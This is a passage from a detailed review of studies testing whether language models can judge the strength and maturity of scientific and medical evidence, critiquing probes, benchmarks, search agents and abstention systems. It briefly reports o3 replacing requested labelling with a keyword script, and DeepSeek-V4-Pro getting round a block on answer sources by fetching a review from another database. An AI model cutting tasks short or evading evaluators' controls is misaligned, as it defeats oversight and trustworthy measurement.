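Strongly supported claims are usually true, so a probe for evidence grade might be detecting truth instead. Tayebi Arasteh tested this on a set in which half the claims at each grade were true and half were false. The grade direction predicted truth at about chance level (AUROC 50.4) and was at right angles to the truth direction, so the grade probe is not simply detecting truth.

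The right angle between the grade and truth directions is weak evidence that the two properties are unconnected, because two directions chosen at random in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. In the original, unbalanced collection, the angle was 89.3 degrees, but the grade direction still predicted truth with an AUROC of 84.2. In the balanced collection, that predictive power disappeared while the angle barely changed, so the angle can't be a good measure of whether two properties are connected.

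A more basic problem with the balanced set is that the only two grades it kept, high and low, came mostly from different sources. Nearly all the low claims came from Evidence Inference, a collection of trial results that has no evidence grades. Tayebi Arasteh labelled its significant findings "low" by a rule of thumb. The high claims came from other sources with a different style, so a probe could tell the two grades apart almost perfectly (99.9) by recognising the source. The test therefore shows that the source of these claims is separate from their truth. It doesn't establish whether evidence strength is also separate from truth.

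### Does changing the signal change the answer?

To test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds, researchers try *steering*, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model writes and checking whether its output changes. Tayebi Arasteh used the formula

*h*′ = *h* + *α* × *n* × *w*

where *h* is the activation at the claim's last token, *w* is the grade direction with length 1, *n* is the typical size of the activations at that layer, and *α* sets the strength and sign of the push.

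Across six models, pushing along the grade direction changed the model's stated certainty no more reliably than pushing along a random one. The grade direction had the larger slope in three models, and the random direction had the larger slope in the other three. The study therefore found no evidence that the grade direction controls how certain a model sounds.

Two other studies suggest that the test may have steered along the wrong direction or at the wrong place. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one direction that tracks how often a model answers a question correctly and another that tracks the confidence it states. The two were nearly perpendicular, and steering along the second changed stated confidence. By analogy, a grade direction could carry real information even if steering along it had no effect on expressed certainty.

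The effect of steering also depends on the token position. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), steering at one token just after the answer strongly raised or lowered stated confidence, but steering at the first token of the answer or at the control positions had no effect. Finding no effect at a single token therefore can't establish that a model doesn't use the information.

### What the labels measure

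The controls take the grades for granted, but most of the grades don't describe the maturity of a claim.

| Source of the claims | Graded claims | Share | Basis of the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trialstreamer, a database of trial reports | 19,870 | 96.4% | Rank of the trial on an automated quality score |
| Catalogue of medical reversals | 395 | 1.9% | "High" for all |
| Community Preventive Services Task Force, a US panel on public health programmes | 224 | 1.1% | The panel's finding and its strength |
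| USPSTF | 122 | 0.6% | Letter grade |

For Trialstreamer, the grade depends on a program's estimate of the probability that a trial has a low risk of bias. The top quarter of trials in the collection were graded "moderate", the middle half "low" and the bottom quarter "very low". These grades are relative, so a trial could move from "low" to "moderate" if someone added worse trials to the collection. A model cannot infer the cut-offs from a single claim.

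Each grade also applies to a single trial. The first trial of a new drug and the fortieth trial of an old one get the same grade if their quality scores are similar, although one claim is emerging and the other may be settled. One finding in the "very low" group is about the roughness of polished and glazed surfaces. Its grade is based only on how that trial ranked, regardless of any other study of the question.

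The quality score comes from a logistic regression on counts of the words and short phrases in a trial's title and abstract (Marshall, Nye and colleagues, 2020, *Trialstreamer*). They trained it on 51,429 abstracts that Cochrane reviewers had rated and tested it on 5,715 others, where it had an AUROC of 0.80. It was much weaker as a yes-or-no classifier. It found only 46% of the low-risk trials, and only 44% of the trials it labelled low-risk were low-risk. Marshall and colleagues wanted it for ranking search results, where a rough ordering is good enough.

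This makes the comparison between the probe and the word counter partly circular. For 96% of the claims, both were predicting the output of another word counter from a snippet of the text it had processed. The word counter being compared with the probe therefore had a built-in advantage, and its win is weak evidence about whether language models represent evidence strength. For the same reason, the probe's success mainly confirms the undisputed point that activations preserve vocabulary.

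A different problem affects the overturned practices, which make up 395 of the 513 "high" claims and nearly all of the claims meant to combine strong evidence with falsehood. The study describes each as a statement of the old belief, but an example it prints in full, about lockable boxes for storing pesticides in Sri Lanka, summarizes the trial that overturned the belief. The example gives the rates of self-poisoning with and without the boxes, states that the boxes did not reduce them, and ends by calling the result a reversal. It is labeled "high" and "false" even though it accurately reports a negative result, so a model that called the evidence for the boxes weak would be marked wrong.

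The USPSTF claims are few, but some of their labels understate the evidence. The scale labels both D and I "very low", a problem described in the second section, even though the study's own categories list the 19 D claims as "settled false". It labels C "low", although a C grade requires at least moderate certainty that the benefit is small. Some of the claims also aren't sentences. One reads "Screening for genital herpes infection", so a model asked to grade the evidence has to guess whether the claim is that screening helps.

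These choices also weaken the finding that models can't state the grade. Suppose an expert thinks that a single small trial seldom deserves more than "low". That would be reasonable, since half the trials in the full Trialstreamer database had 66 participants or fewer. The expert would answer "low" for nearly all the Trialstreamer claims and be right about 48% of the time, with a rank correlation close to zero. The study would have excluded the expert, because it dropped any model that gave the same grade in more than 80% of its answers.

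The study supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. The grades these models stated did not follow an automated ranking of trial quality, and a trained classifier could partly recover that ranking from either the activations or the text. These labels can't show whether the models could have given sensible grades for whole bodies of evidence.

Tayebi Arasteh also proposes using a probe to flag claims with low or very low grades for a human to check. The probe's median AUROC was 69.2 and its median accuracy was 70.6%. But 72.9% of the test claims had one of those grades, so flagging every claim would have been slightly more accurate. The probe can still help someone with time to check only a few claims, but according to the study, an ordinary text classifier does about as well.

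### Neighbouring signals

Other probing studies have looked for properties that resemble maturity. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) object that most truth probes classify every statement as either true or false. They trained separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither" in 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, and found that "neither" has its own signal. Two-way probes often confidently classify "neither" statements as true or false.

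Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built their "neither" statements from invented names, such as a city called Staakess in a country called Marbate, to ensure that the statements were not in the models' training data. The probe may therefore be detecting unfamiliar names rather than a lack of evidence. An emerging scientific claim usually combines familiar words in a new way, and a contested one may have appeared in training thousands of times, so the signal might not appear for either.

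Their criticism of reading only the last token also applies to the grade probe. Their method searches all the tokens in a statement for the informative ones, and it transferred better to new datasets than the last-token probes did.

More researchers have studied confidence than evidence strength. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that probes could recover well-calibrated probabilities from a forecasting model whose stated probabilities were overconfident. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that activations just before an answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.59. A confidence signal can therefore be easy to detect in a model's activations but predict correctness poorly.

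The probes in the forecasting study also tracked how much a piece of evidence had influenced the forecast, including influence that the model's written reasoning did not mention. This is closer to a measure of a claim's maturity than the model's confidence is. Researchers could adapt the method for the test suggested in the first section by showing a model one new study and measuring how far its internal probability moves.

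Fewer studies have used probes on questions of scientific consensus. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) examined three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Probes separated neutral prompts from strongly sceptical ones perfectly in Llama and Qwen, and with 72% accuracy in Mistral. They detected the user's scepticism, which appeared in the wording of the prompt. All three topics are settled science, so the experiment had no contested or emerging claims for comparison.

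### A fairer test

Tayebi Arasteh suggests using claims that share their wording but differ in their evidence. For example, a researcher could take many pairs of drugs for the same condition, one tested in dozens of trials and the other in only one, and write the same sentence about both. If the drugs in the test were absent from the training set, word counts would give almost no information about the strength of the evidence. The researcher would also need to match the drugs by how often their names appear in ordinary text, because a probe might otherwise detect how well known a drug is instead of how strong its evidence is.

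For simple facts, Poulis and colleagues found that asking a model whether a statement was correct produced a truth direction almost perpendicular to the one they got from the statement alone. The grade probe used claims with no question attached, so it could have missed a signal that forms only when a model has to judge the evidence. Probing the activations both with and without a question about the evidence would test for such a signal.

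## How well models grade claims from memory, with search and from the studies themselves

A model can grade a claim from memory, with web search, or from studies it is given. A high score from memory may show only that the model saw the grade during training, and a high score with search may show only that it looked the grade up. Giving the model the studies comes closest to testing whether it can judge evidence.

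### Restoring the IPCC's labels from memory

Many findings in IPCC reports end with a confidence level in brackets. *CLIMATEX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) collected such sentences from the three main volumes of the Sixth Assessment Report, removed the labels and asked models to choose the missing one from low, medium, high and very high. It reserved 300 sentences for testing.

In June 2023, GPT-4 restored 44.3% of the labels without examples and 47.0% after seeing four. Random guessing would get 25%, and three college-educated people with no climate expertise got about 36%. GPT-4 may have recalled some of the labels from its training data. If the levels are numbered from 0 to 3, a perfect model's average answer rises by 1 for each step up in the true level. GPT-4's rose by 0.40 on the first volume, which was published before the training data of the related model GPT-3.5 ended, but by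 only 0.20 on the two later volumes. The volumes also cover different subjects, which could explain the difference instead.

In 2025, Lacombe and colleagues repeated the test with newer models.

| Who or what restored the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |
| Small classifier trained on the other ClimateX sentences | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, at its best reasoning setting | 45.0% |
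| GPT-4o | 44.0% |
| Keyword script written by OpenAI's o3 | 40.7% |
| Non-experts | 36.2% |

Lacombe and colleagues report marked progress since early 2023, but they compare the new models with GPT-3.5, which scored 39.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled only five more sentences correctly than GPT-4 did two years earlier when it was given examples. The test had 300 sentences, so the margin of error on each score is about six percentage points.

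The small classifier had 355 million parameters and was trained on the 7,794 sentences outside the test set. It saw no studies, so it must have relied on each sentence's wording and subject. o3 used a cruder version of this approach. It responded that labelling all 300 sentences would take too long, and eventually wrote a script that graded them by keyword, giving "high" to sentences with "very likely", for example, and "medium" to those with "suggest". The script outperformed the non-experts. Like the word counter in the previous section, both methods recovered a fair share of the grades without any knowledge of the evidence.

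### Overrated claims and longer reasoning

Nearly all the models overrated claims with low or medium confidence. This was partly unavoidable for the low-confidence claims, because "low" was the lowest rating and any mistake had to be an overestimate. A model that gives middle ratings when it is uncertain will also overrate low-confidence claims and underrate high-confidence ones.

The average error across all levels is more informative, and by that measure most of the models were overconfident. The most accurate, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave answers that were only slightly too high, by 0.07 of a level. GPT-4o's were too high by 0.28 and Llama 3 70B's by 0.44.

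Lacombe and colleagues also varied how many tokens Gemini 2.5 Flash could use for reasoning before answering. Its accuracy was 41.7% with no reasoning and peaked at 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens. Accuracy fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. Overconfidence grew from 6% to 21% as the budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens.

The paper concludes that more reasoning consistently harms calibration. Its accuracy figures support a weaker claim, because the longest reasoning did exactly as well as none. The best result was only ten more sentences graded correctly than with no reasoning, which could be chance, though the worst result was 28 fewer than the best. The paper tested only one model across the full range of reasoning budgets.

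In the parallel test, models had to name the group IARC had assigned to each agent. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66.9% without reasoning and 62.4% with it, and its overconfidence rose from 16% to 36%. Lacombe and colleagues take the higher accuracy as a sign that their results extend beyond climate science, but recall is at least as likely an explanation. IARC publishes its classifications as a list, and a chemical's name reveals little about the research on it, so a model must either remember the group or work it out from remembered studies.

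### Did search find the evidence or the answer?

Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues infer that models are limited mainly by access to evidence rather than by their ability to reason. But the dataset is online, and so are the IPCC reports, which contain every test sentence with its label. The paper describes no step to keep these pages out of the search results, and its discussion of limitations covers only what models may have seen in training.

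The size of the improvement also suggests copying. The IPCC has no formula for its confidence levels, so a second team of experts would be unlikely to match 89% of the first team's labels. A model that weighed the evidence itself should also fall short of that. The 89.3% is therefore poor evidence that search helps models judge how mature a claim is. Repeating the test with the reports and the dataset blocked would show how much of the improvement remains.

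This kind of leak is common. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined what search agents read while answering six sets of medical questions. On one older set, MedMCQA, an agent called Tongyi Deep Research came across the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. In the main group that Wang and colleagues analysed, it got about 97% of those questions right. They estimate that leaks raised overall scores by up to 4%. The effect on ClimateX could be far larger, because every answer there sits beside the exact sentence a model would search for.

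### Blocking the answer

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, ran the missing control in medicine. They turned Cochrane reviews into questions and had models answer each in a paragraph. Agents could find the review online in one condition, while in the other a filter removed Cochrane's pages, pages that mentioned Cochrane or the review's title, and search results published after the review. The test used 268 reviews published after the original models' training data ended.

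To score an answer, a model split it into individual facts. *Precision* is the share of those facts that the review supports, lowered if other facts in the answer contradict the review. *Recall* is the share of the reviewers' conclusions that appear in the answer. F1 combines the two and runs from 0 to 1. The reviewers' conclusions scored 0.95 when entered as if a model had written them.

| Model | Memory only | Search, review reachable | Search, review blocked |
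|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| o3-deep-research | not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |

Every system did worse with the review blocked, by 0.020 to 0.172. Search then gave no clear benefit to the three models that also answered from memory. The filter may have caused part of the drop by removing useful pages by mistake, but a hand check of 150 search outputs suggests this was rare. A bigger problem is keeping the answer out of the models' reach. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced a review's identification number from memory and used it to fetch the article from another database, until the researchers closed that route.

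Newer models do better. With the review blocked, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, compared with 0.337 for the best of the original systems. Some of that gain could come from memory, since a model released in late 2026 may have been trained on reviews from 2025.

Jung and colleagues also read 20 logs of agents at work. In 18, the agent made a mistake in combining the evidence, such as inventing an effect size or overstating the certainty of evidence that was "very uncertain". Only six involved errors in finding or choosing sources. Even with access to the review, reporting its conclusion with the qualifications is much harder than copying a one-word label. OpenEvidence, a search tool for doctors, was not blocked from the review, but it scored 0.522, and about half its answers contradicted the review at least once.

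A search can also mislead when it finds no answer key. An agent reads only some of the relevant papers, and the ranking of the results influences which ones, so it could read only one side of a divided literature and report a contested claim as settled. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) tests a statistical correction for this on questions from systematic reviews. With the correction, opposing rankings changed the estimated balance of evidence 39% less than with a simple average of the papers the agent had read.

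### Handing models the studies

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, took search out of the problem. Their test, MedEvidence, has 284 questions based on 100 Cochrane reviews and supplies the studies behind each conclusion, in full where licences allow and otherwise as abstracts. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another. Models choose from five answers:

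- *Higher*
- *Lower*
- *No difference*
- *Uncertain effect*: the reviewers analysed the data but could not reach a conclusion.
- *Insufficient data*: the reviewers found too little to analyse.

Of 24 models, DeepSeek V3 scored highest, at 62.4% (95% interval 56.4% to 68.5%), and GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%. Models trained to reason were not consistently better, extra medical training didn't help, and size made little difference above 70 billion parameters. Some of the lowest scores reflect formatting problems, as eight models gave a valid answer less than 60% of the time.

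All the models did badly when the right answer was "uncertain effect". They tended not to choose it and often answered "no difference" instead. One question compared daily COVID tests for pupils who had been in contact with a case with ten days of isolation. The only study estimated the rate of infections with symptoms under daily testing at 0.96 times the rate under isolation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.22. The reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. No model got this right. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", which makes a claim with weak evidence sound as if it has been settled as false.

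Models also made the opposite error. DeepSeek V3 saw two studies of drainage after surgery, one favouring drainage and one finding no difference, and answered "uncertain effect". The reviewers had pooled the numbers and found no significant difference overall. Again, all 24 models were wrong. Conflicting results from individual studies don't make a claim contested if the combined data are clear, and checking that requires calculating the combined result.

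### What the fall from 92% to 41% measures

Polzak and colleagues also report that models do worse when fewer of the studies agree with the review. DeepSeek V3 was right 92.5% of the time when every study agreed with it and 41.2% when none did. They conclude that models, unlike experts, lack scepticism about what the studies report.

That may be true, but the measure of agreement is partly circular. The researchers had DeepSeek V3 answer the question from each study alone, and counted the study as agreeing with the review if the two answers matched. A study can therefore count as disagreeing because DeepSeek V3 misread it. The questions with no agreement are by definition those that the same model had already got wrong from every study separately, so a low score on them is to be expected. People would have to judge the agreement before the fall could measure scepticism.

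Studies can also disagree with a review for reasons unrelated to how trustworthy they are. Five small trials might each find no significant effect while their pooled data show a clear benefit. A model that answered "no difference" would be making a statistical error that more scepticism wouldn't fix.

Accuracy also rose with the GRADE rating of the evidence. This overlaps with the weakness on questions whose answer was "uncertain effect", because most of those questions had low-rated evidence.

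The researchers then tried a prompt that asked models to consider study quality. For each article, the model had to describe the study's design and participants and assign an evidence level from a table. It then answered the question from these summaries. The link between accuracy and evidence rating remained. Five of the weakest models improved, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy dropped by nearly 20%.

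Advice about quality may still be useful. The new procedure replaced the articles with the model's own summaries, which may have left out numbers needed for grading. The table also ranked study designs, with reviews of trials at the top and expert opinion at the bottom. Such a ranking is little help in identifying missing data or an unvalidated scale, two of the problems that lead GRADE reviewers to lower a rating. A fairer test would keep the articles and ask about each of GRADE's five reasons separately.

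In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) had models write the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses. Models with source material did consistently better than models working from memory, but when the material contained false findings, every model built them into a plausible conclusion. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) examines 14 selected clinical cases in which several papers came from the same trial, and reports that models gave the repeated evidence too much weight. Its title implies that models can count such papers separately even after noticing that they share a trial. This error could lead a model to mistake an emerging claim for a settled one, as in the first section's example of 98 papers based on two datasets.

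### Agents that gather their own evidence

MedEvidence supplies the right studies, but in practice someone has to find them. The October 2026 paper *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* tests agents that find studies themselves, using 718 claims from biology, astronomy and nuclear physics. A typical claim is that one protein activates another. The agents searched for papers, so they could not look up the database entries the labels came from.

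The paper's own agent, ProClaim, works in rounds:

1. It searches for papers on the claim.
2. A smaller model extracts the relevant facts and marks each as supporting, refuting or neutral.
3. The agent adds the facts to a list stored outside its working text.
4. A small trained classifier scores whether the list is sufficient. If not, the agent searches again, for up to four rounds.

The final verdict is "support", "refute" or "uncertain". Every agent in the comparison ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning switched off.

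Across all the claims, ProClaim matched the databases 73% of the time, compared with 68% for both Claude Code and Codex, two general-purpose agents with the same search tools. The list of facts seems to help. On a sample of 200 claims, the same model was right 77% of the time when it read only the extracted facts, 70% when it read the full papers and 65% when it read the abstracts.

On two of the biology sets, five abstracts from a quick automatic search led to only 52.2% agreement, less than with the single expert-chosen abstract described in the third section. The model often answered "refute" when it just hadn't found support.

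However, the databases have only "support" and "refute" labels, so "uncertain" always counts as a mismatch. The last figure in each cell below corrects for this by dividing the matches by the share of claims that the agent answered.

| Source of the claims | ProClaim: matched / uncertain / matched when it answered | Claude Code: the same |
|---|---|---|
| SIGNOR (proteins) | 80% / 12% / 91% | 83% / 4% / 86% |
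| ConnectomeDB (cell signals) | 78% / 5% / 82% | 74% / 5% / 78% |
| ExTRI (gene regulation) | 72% / 14% / 84% | 82% / 10% / 91% |
| NUBASE (atomic nuclei) | 52% / 36% / 81% | 22% / 65% / 63% |
| NASA (planets) | 66% / 14% / 77% | 55% / 33% / 82% |

On the planet claims, ProClaim looks 11 points better, but Claude Code was right more often when it gave a verdict. Which agent is preferable depends on how bad a wrong verdict is compared with no verdict.

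Of the 85 nuclear physics claims, 77 have the label "support", so always answering "support" would score 91%, far above every agent tested. An agent would need to score higher than that to show any skill at telling real nuclear states from mistaken reports.

### Declining to answer

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a system that can decline to answer. A language model splits a claim into conditions that must hold for the claim to be true. A separate, smaller model then compares each condition with every sentence of the evidence. For each condition, it gives one score for the strongest support found in any sentence and another for the strongest contradiction.

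Fixed rules turn the scores into a verdict. The system labels a claim refuted if the evidence contradicts any critical condition, and supported if the evidence supports all of them. Otherwise, the verdict is "not enough information". The system's confidence is the largest gap between the two scores on any critical condition, and it withholds the verdict if that gap is too small.

The researchers tested six language models, including GPT-5.2, on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, and PubMedQA, a dataset of medical questions answered yes, no or maybe. They conclude that abstaining at the right times matters more than the choice of model. The setup favours that conclusion because the language models mainly wrote the conditions, while the same small model always judged the evidence.

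On PubMedQA, abstaining didn't lower the error rate at the levels of abstention the paper tabulates. With GPT-4o mini, the error rate was 51.5% when the system answered every question and 56.0% when it answered only the 80% it was most confident about. The rate rose for all six models, though only from 65.0% to 65.6% for GPT-5.2. Confidence was therefore a poor guide to which answers were right, and any gains must come from answering far fewer questions. Splitting the questions also seems to have lowered accuracy, which rose from 35% to 55% with GPT-5.2 when the researchers skipped that step.

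On SciFact, abstaining on a fifth of the claims cut errors from about 60% to 51%, but another result casts doubt on the test. When the researchers switched off the evidence check, the system gave every claim the same default verdict and scored 100%. That can happen only if every claim had the same label, which by the system's rules must be "not enough information". If so, the system wrongly judged about 60% of the claims to be true or false, and the test can't show whether it recognises claims that really are true or false.

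### One label for two kinds of doubt

Even a system that abstained perfectly would not be grading maturity, because its "uncertain" could mean several things. The confidence score of Abdaljalil and colleagues has this problem. The best evidence might score 0.9 for both support and contradiction on a contested claim, but 0.05 for both on an emerging claim that hardly anyone has studied. The gap between support and contradiction is 0 in both cases, so the system withholds its verdict on both claims and the reader can't tell them apart. The mean in the first section's toy example had the same weakness.

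The verdicts themselves also mix the two kinds of doubt, and each system does so in its own way.

| Test or system | Little or no evidence | Much evidence, but conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| MedEvidence | Insufficient data, or uncertain effect | Uncertain effect, unless pooling settles it |
| ProClaim | Uncertain, or refute if a thorough search finds no support | Uncertain |
| Abdaljalil and colleagues, on SciFact | Not enough information | Refute, if the contradiction is strong enough |

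MedEvidence comes closest to separating contested claims from emerging ones, but its "uncertain effect" label covers both a single imprecise trial and several large trials with conflicting results. Some prompts in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) offer only "higher", "lower", "no difference" and "uncertain", which removes even that partial distinction.

ProClaim uses "refute" to mean only that the evidence doesn't justify accepting a claim, but readers will probably think that somebody tested the claim and found it false. An untested idea would then look the same as one that decades of research had ruled out, as on the merged scale used by Tayebi Arasteh.

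The claim checker in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) answers "not enough evidence" whenever its two models give different verdicts, so the label doesn't always reflect the state of the science. One model's error in interpreting a sentence could trigger it even for a claim with overwhelming support. When a model has high confidence that a claim is contested, it should be able to report the dispute confidently instead of abstaining.

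Two of these systems already collect most of the information needed to separate contested claims from emerging ones. Abdaljalil and colleagues could report the support and contradiction scores separately instead of subtracting one from the other. ProClaim's list marks each fact as supporting or refuting and links it to a paper, so the system could count the independent studies on each side. To check such reports, researchers would need a test set in which experts had labelled claims as contested or emerging, because when the only labels are "support" and "refute", an agent scores best by always choosing one of them.

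## Whether models keep up when the evidence changes

An evidence grade can be right when an expert body publishes it and wrong five years later. Language models learn from text written both before and after such changes. That text is likely to support the older verdict more often, because writers have had longer to repeat an early study and because a revision adds new text without deleting what it replaces.

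Suppose authors mention a finding 100 times a year for ten years. A large trial then overturns it, and authors switch to mentioning only the new result, at the same rate. Two years later, the training text contains 1,000 mentions of the old result and 200 of the new one. If training gave every mention equal weight and ignored dates, the model would give the old result 83% of the time. In practice, some authors keep citing overturned work, which worsens the imbalance, but developers can reduce it by giving recent text more weight.

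### Questions whose answers changed

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, looked for this bias in medicine. They collected the abstracts of Cochrane reviews published from 2000 to January 2024. GPT-4o mini turned each abstract into a question and labelled the reviewers' conclusion "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The resulting dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions. Cochrane reviewed 1,535 questions more than once, and the label changed for 512 of them. These 512, which two annotators checked by hand, form a second dataset, MedChangeQA.

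Every label in MedChangeQA changed, so the totals before and after are enough to work out the kinds of change.

| Change between the last two different verdicts | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From "not enough information" to supported or refuted | 237 | 46% |
| From supported or refuted to "not enough information" | 160 | 31% |
| Between supported and refuted | 115 | 22% |

The commonest change is a claim maturing as evidence arrives. Fewer than a quarter of the cases are outright reversals.

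One question is whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary tract infections in children. *Long-term antibiotics for preventing recurrent urinary tract infection in children* (2006), a Cochrane review, found eight studies with 618 children. Antibiotics lowered the risk of another positive urine culture to 0.44 times the risk with placebo or no treatment, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.19 to 1.00. The reviewers concluded that large, properly randomised trials were needed.

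Cochrane's 2019 update, under the same title, covers 16 studies with 2,036 children. In the trials where staff could not foresee which treatment the next child would get, antibiotics lowered the risk of a repeat infection with symptoms to 0.68 times the risk without them (0.48 to 0.95). The reviewers now concluded that antibiotics "may reduce" the risk, that the benefit may be small, and that doctors must weigh it against bacterial resistance. The two versions measured different outcomes, but the estimated benefit was no larger in 2019, and the conclusion changed because there were more and better trials.

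Vladika and colleagues label the 2019 conclusion "supported", which leaves out its "may" and "small". They instructed GPT-4o mini to choose "supported" or "refuted" even if the reviewers had low certainty. A model that answered "not enough information" because it judged the evidence weak would get the same mark as one that had memorised the old review. They also date the earlier conclusion to 2011, although the same sentence appears in the 2006 version.

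In an example that runs in the opposite direction, a 2014 Cochrane review strongly supported giving probiotics to premature babies to prevent a dangerous bowel disease. The 2023 update rated the evidence as low to moderate certainty and called for more large trials, and its label is "not enough information". Mistral 24B answered "supported" and cited the 2014 review by year, so it was clearly repeating an outdated verdict.

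### How often models gave the old answer

Vladika and colleagues had eight models answer 512 questions from memory by choosing one of three labels. The models chose the outdated label for between 32.0% (OLMo 2 13B) and 40.6% (DeepSeek V3) of the questions. Vladika and colleagues conclude that all eight rely on outdated knowledge, but OLMo 2 and Llama 3.3 70B chose the outdated label no more often than random guessing would (33%).

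DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o (39.4%) exceeded 33% by more than chance would explain, but the excess could come from caution. A model that answered "not enough information" to every question would match the outdated label 46% of the time without recalling any reviews.

OLMo 2's training text, a corpus of about 3 trillion tokens called Dolma, is public, so Vladika and colleagues could search it for the title of every review. The average number of hits fell almost steadily from older reviews to newer ones. This fits the argument about repetition, but it doesn't show that repetition caused the outdated answers. An updated review can keep its title, as the antibiotics review did, and a count of titles then can't distinguish the versions. OLMo 2 also gave the fewest outdated answers of the eight models, even though it was the one trained on the text they searched.

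In a test on clinical guidelines, by contrast, all 14 models chose the current recommendation more often than the superseded one (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*). The test has 721 multiple-choice questions about differences between older and newer guidelines from the same organisation. Each question offers the current recommendation, the superseded one, two wrong alternatives and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the superseded one 15.1%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 54.9% and 25.3%.

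Accuracy fell roughly linearly as guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the models' training cutoffs. This is consistent with new findings taking years to spread through the text. When asked what the older guideline had recommended, the models did far worse, reaching 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current guidance. They often gave the current recommendation but not the one it replaced, so they don't simply favour the oldest verdict.

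Guan and colleagues also tested whether models could identify when a recommendation changed. For each year from 2000 to 2026, they asked whether the old recommendation agreed with the latest guideline as of that year, and asked the same about the new one. The answers should switch in the year of the update. GPT-5 produced that pattern in 3.6% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 1.8%. The test is strict because each case requires 54 answers. If a single mistake breaks the pattern, a model that gave each answer correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, would produce the pattern in only 6% of cases.

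### Recognising a revision and applying all of it

A model may fail to apply new guidance even when the prompt contains it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested this with ChronoEvo, a set of 1,709 changes to clinical recommendations. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and supporting passages from the new guideline, and asked for an updated recommendation. GPT-5 then judged each answer in three ways:

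- *Recognition*: the answer reflects the direction of the change.
- *Clinical correctness*: the answer is consistent with the current recommendation.
- *Full incorporation*: the answer includes every clinically important part of the change, such as who qualifies, the dose and the strength of the recommendation.

In a hypothetical example, a guideline changes from "offer the drug to all adults" to "consider the drug for adults over 60 with healthy kidneys". A model that answers "offer the drug only to adults over 60" has recognised the change but not fully incorporated it, because the answer omits the requirement for healthy kidneys and keeps "offer", which is firmer than "consider".

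| Model | Recognition | Clinical correctness | Full incorporation | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% | 36.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% | 32.3 points |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% | 26.4 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% | 20.1 points |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest model in the test. It missed some part of the change in 22% of its answers, but only 8% were clinically incorrect, so most of its incomplete answers were still acceptable advice.

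Some gap is inevitable because full incorporation is the stricter standard, but the set-up may have widened it. The prompt asked for a concise answer, which encourages omissions, and the models didn't see the new recommendation in the wording that GPT-5 used for grading. If the passages left out one of the recommendation's conditions, a model could have supplied it only from memory.

Models seldom repeated outdated advice. Qwen3-4B, which Zeng and colleagues studied in most detail, kept superseded content in 5.9% of its answers. The rate was highest, at 10.7%, when the guideline had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, compared with 3.0% when it had added a new one. This is worrying because changes in strength or certainty are the closest thing in ChronoEvo to a change in maturity. However, the result comes from one small model, and the 10.7% represents only 16 cases.

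The researchers then told Qwen3-4B explicitly to put the new evidence first. Superseded content fell to 4.3% and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%, but full incorporation barely changed, from 58.5% to 59.3%. That makes sense if the main problem is that the model leaves out parts of the new guidance.

Two doctors checked 300 answers without seeing GPT-5's judgements. They found that 277 (92.3%) recognised the change and 156 (52.0%) fully incorporated it, a gap of 40.3 points. GPT-5 had judged 57.3% of the same answers complete, so its figures for the other models may also be slightly too high. The sample included extra cases of the harder kinds, so the doctors' gap is larger than it would be for the whole set. Of the 144 incomplete answers, the doctors judged 61 clinically incorrect.

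### Training on contrasts

Instead of putting new guidance in the prompt, a developer can train the model on it. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, tried this with cancer guidelines from the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network. Their method has three steps:

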